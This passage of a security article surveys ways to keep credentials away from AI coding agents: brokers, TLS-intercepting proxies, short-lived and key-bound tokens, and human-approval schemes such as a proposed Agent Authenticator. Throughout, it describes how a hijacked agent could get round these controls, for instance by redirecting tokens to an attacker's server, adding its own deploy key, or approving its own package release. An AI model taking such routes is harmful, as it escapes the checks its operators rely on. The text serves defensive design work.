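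*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes separating a group of healthcare agents from their keys. An audit had found credentials in shell start-up files and in configuration files that any user could read. A proxy in a separate container now holds the keys, so someone who hijacks an agent can send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the keys.

The destination matters just as much, because an agent that could name any host could have the broker send the token to an attacker's server. Corvic, which sells a broker, tested its own product for this in September 2026. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a request to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it held no credential. The token did not appear in the responses from three services that return whatever they receive. All 16 checks passed, but they didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination.

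A request to the right host can also be dangerous. fnox's example rule allows POST requests to any path under `/repos/example/`. One of those paths adds a deploy key, an SSH key that gives access to a repository. If the token has administrator rights for the repository, the agent could add its own key and use it to bypass the broker. The developer needs to list each permitted action and give the token only the rights those actions require.

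*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further and restricts the content of requests. Its prototype checks each request body against a description of the permitted fields. In scripted tests, the API key leaked every time the agent was given it directly, but never when the agent went through the broker. The tests provide little evidence about misuse, because every attempt to use a credential outside its limits failed even without the broker. The broker added a negligible delay of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request to a local server.

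Brokers also put many secrets in one place. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many AI providers. Attackers added code to LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines running it, and they took more than 300 gigabytes of data in the wider campaign. A company that installs a broker has to protect the broker better than it protected the individual keys.

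### Getting a secret into encrypted traffic

Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts requests with a protocol called TLS. An ordinary proxy passes this traffic on without being able to read it, so it can't replace a placeholder. Anthropic describes two solutions in its guide to deploying agents:

- The agent calls a custom tool, and a program outside its environment makes the authenticated request. This works well for Git and databases.
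- The proxy decrypts the traffic, changes it and encrypts it again. The agent's environment has to trust a certificate authority that belongs to the proxy.

Some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly. The service rejects them because they have only the placeholder, and the developer may spend a while working out why.

The broker also has to put the secret where the service requires it. Corvic's broker sent one key in a header to an economic data service that required it in the web address, and the request failed. fnox replaces placeholders only in headers, while Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that can also replace them in the request body.

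If a broker logs in to a website with a password, it must also keep the resulting cookie from the agent, because the cookie is usually a bearer credential too.

### Which requests need a person

A broker can limit approval fatigue by allowing requests that only read data and asking about those that change something.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends rules that reduce the number of prompts. But it says that software should ask for confirmation of each potentially dangerous action and never save an approval for later. In its example, a user approves a legitimate edit to a shell start-up file, and the saved approval may let an attacker edit the same file a week later.

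Hartman suggests limiting how many approvals an agent can request, requiring a pause after several in a row, and sometimes making a harmless request look suspicious to test whether the approver is paying attention. Requests that nobody answers within five minutes fail. For the riskiest actions, the approver has to use a FIDO credential, which an agent can't imitate by clicking a button. Hartman accepts that technical measures can't fully solve approval fatigue.

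### Exchanging a signature for a token

Some services let software exchange a signature for a short-lived token, so nobody has to store a permanent secret. For a cloud account, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks a helper program for access.
2. The helper prepares a statement that names the account and an expiry time, and asks the hardware to sign it.
3. If the key requires approval, the developer gives a touch or a fingerprint.
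4. The helper sends the signed statement to the cloud provider.
5. The provider checks the signature and returns a token that lasts, for example, 15 minutes.
6. The agent uses the token for as many requests as it likes until then.

The hardware requires the developer's approval for each use of the key, but that approval releases a token. The token's short life only limits the damage if someone steals it.

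Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub can all issue short-lived tokens. Hartman prefers them to a proxy because the agent then contacts the service directly, which is faster and doesn't depend on one machine handling all the traffic. That makes sense for unattended work, but a proxy is better when each action needs approval, because once a broker has handed over a token, the agent can use it without going through the broker again.

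In Hartman's design, the broker uses a long-lived credential from a vault to get these tokens. If the provider accepts a signature from a hardware key instead, the vault doesn't need to contain a secret that works elsewhere. For services that offer neither, Hartman allows a broker to give the agent the real credential and revoke it after the task, but advises against this for anything new. If the revocation fails, the agent keeps a working credential.

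### Binding the token to a key

A service can make copied tokens useless by accepting them only from a client that proves it has a particular private key. One method is DPoP, which IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* defines. (The IETF is the main standards body for internet protocols.)

1. The client creates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it asks for a token.
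2. The service issues a token tied to the public key.
3. For each request, the client signs a proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the proof against both the request and the key tied to the token.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it fixes where a payment request goes but not the amount.

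*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, defines the alternative, an access token bound to the client's certificate. Normally only the server proves its identity when an HTTPS connection opens. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The service accepts the token only if this is the certificate the token is bound to.

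| | Bearer token | Token with DPoP | Token with mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the client signs** | Never | At each request | When a connection opens |
| **Can a thief use a copied token without the key?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Can a hijacked agent use the token where it is?** | Yes | Yes, if it can have the key sign | Yes, if it can have the key sign |
| **Does a person have to approve?** | No | No | No |

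A developer could involve a person by choosing a key that needs a touch for each signature. With DPoP this would mean one touch per request, and with mutual TLS one per connection. Neither standard requires a touch, and the service couldn't determine from the signature whether anyone had touched the key.

How well binding protects a token also depends on where the key is kept. In Hartman's design, the agent creates the DPoP key itself, and someone who steals both the key and the token can use them anywhere. A non-exportable key prevents this because it can't be copied.

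Proof-of-possession checks such as DPoP work only with services that support them. According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request, and an open-banking standard accepts it as one of two methods. If a service accepts only plain API keys, a broker can check the agent's proof and then add the API key to the request. This protects the connection between the agent and the broker, but the service still receives a bearer credential.

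### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, combines hardware keys, bound tokens and human approval. A background program outside the agent's reach holds a separate key for each service. A person sets the agent's limits in a document called a mandate, which lists the services it may use, the actions it may take, when permission ends, and which actions need fresh approval. The person signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, a FIDO credential for logging in to websites. The mandate's hash replaces the website's challenge, so existing devices can sign it.

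Suppose the mandate lets an agent push to one repository until Friday and requires fresh approval for publishing a package. When the agent pushes, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs without asking anyone. When it wants to publish version 2.4:

1. The program that launched the agent reads the registry's address from the live connection, so the model can't substitute another.
2. The authenticator checks the mandate and sends a summary of the action to the person's phone.
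3. The person approves with the passkey, which signs a hash of the action, the address, the registry's challenge and other details.
4. The authenticator signs the same details with the key for that registry and attaches the approval.
5. The registry checks everything and issues a short-lived token, bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

The approval covers one particular action, as with payments under EU rules. But the process produces a token, so the limit holds only if the registry restricts that token to publishing version 2.4. The passkey also signs a hash, so the person has to rely on the summary the phone displays.

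Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements of speed, usability or security. Ganesan judges from reports of the incidents that the design would have blocked both the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm if npm and GitHub had adopted it. For services that support none of the design's methods, the authenticator would get ordinary tokens through a broker. The authenticator also has to recognise which programs belong to the agent, and on most desktop systems an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check.

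### When "presence" doesn't mean a person

Ganesan compares the proposal with a July 2026 draft, *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), and describes the draft's keys as usable only while a verified user is present. The draft defines presence more broadly. It means that all the conditions for using a key currently hold, for example that a computer is running the expected software and still has permission to do its job, so an unattended server can be present. The draft discusses the user's own presence only in a short passage on agents.

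Nguyen-Huu and colleagues work for the security company WinMagic and submitted the draft to the IETF as individuals, so it is not a standard. They use this definition to argue against replacing keys on a schedule. Companies regularly replace software keys to limit how long any copy somebody may have made will work. If a key can't leave the hardware, there is no copy to disable. The key also stops working when a condition fails, so the computer can lose access without anyone sending a revocation message. And missing a renewal while offline doesn't end the computer's access.

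This is a good argument about copying, provided that the hardware is sound. ROCA and TPM-Fail exposed keys that should have been safe in hardware, and a key that isn't changed regularly would stay exposed until somebody replaced it. The argument doesn't address misuse, because a hijacked agent on a laptop with the right software meets the same conditions as one that hasn't been hijacked.

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

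- A failed condition prevents the next signature but doesn't close a connection that is already open.
- Software observes the conditions, so an attacker who takes deep control of the system could falsify them.
- Copying a virtual machine can also copy the key in its virtual TPM, unless the platform prevents it.
- Withdrawing one permission from a healthy machine still requires a message from outside.
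- The approach doesn't suit programs that run for milliseconds on shared hardware.

The draft also leaves bearer tokens out of scope. A GitHub token in a broker's vault is still a secret that someone can copy, so the argument against rotation doesn't apply to it.

### Four credentials for one coding agent

Suppose a coding agent runs in a virtual machine that can't reach the developer's files or security key and can connect to other services only through brokers. It works with a repository, publishes a package, manages a cloud account and queries a database. Each credential calls for a different arrangement:

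| Credential | Arrangement | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Repository push** | A broker runs the push with an SSH key on a security key | One commit to one branch |
| **Package publishing** | The build service exchanges a signature for a short-lived token | One release |
| **Cloud account** | A hardware key signs a request for a short-lived token | A period of access with narrow permissions |
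| **Database password** | A gateway logs in and passes on queries | One statement that changes data |

The agent doesn't need a token to push to a GitHub repository, because GitHub accepts SSH keys. The agent gives the broker a commit and a branch name. The broker shows the changes, the developer touches the security key, and the broker runs `git push`. An SSH signature doesn't cover the branch, but the broker sets the branch before the touch. Jin and colleagues also have their broker run SSH commands itself, because a service that signs for the agent is harder to restrict. The broker should push from its own clean copy of the repository, because Git can run scripts called hooks during a push, and a hook from the agent's copy would run with the broker's rights.

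**Package publishing.** Ganesan recommends trusted publishing, which npm and other registries support. The service that builds the package sends the registry a signed statement of which repository the build came from, and receives a short-lived token for the release. The developer's laptop then holds no publishing token for malware to steal. The build service signs the statement automatically, so the developer also has to set it to wait for a named person's approval before each release. GitHub lets that person approve on its website or through its API, and fnox's example rule would allow requests to the API path for approvals. The agent's broker must block that path, or the agent may be able to approve its own release.

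**Cloud account.** Replacing a placeholder doesn't work well with Amazon's cloud, because the client signs each request with its secret instead of sending the secret. A short-lived token is more practical. The developer might touch the key once for an hour of read-only access, and again for 15 minutes of permission to change one test system. Nobody approves the individual requests, so the permissions have to be narrow enough that a hijacked agent couldn't do serious damage before the token expires. If the provider can bind the token to a key, the developer should turn that on.

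**Database password.** PostgreSQL's usual login method also calculates a response from the password, so a broker can't just replace a placeholder with the real password. The agent needs a gateway that understands the database's protocol. hoop.dev sells one that holds the credential, records each interaction and can require approval. The gateway could use a read-only account for ordinary queries and a second account for changes, which the developer approves one statement at a time. Because the first account is read-only, the database rejects a change disguised as a query. The password still needs replacing regularly, since anyone who breaks into the gateway can copy it, but only the gateway needs the new one.
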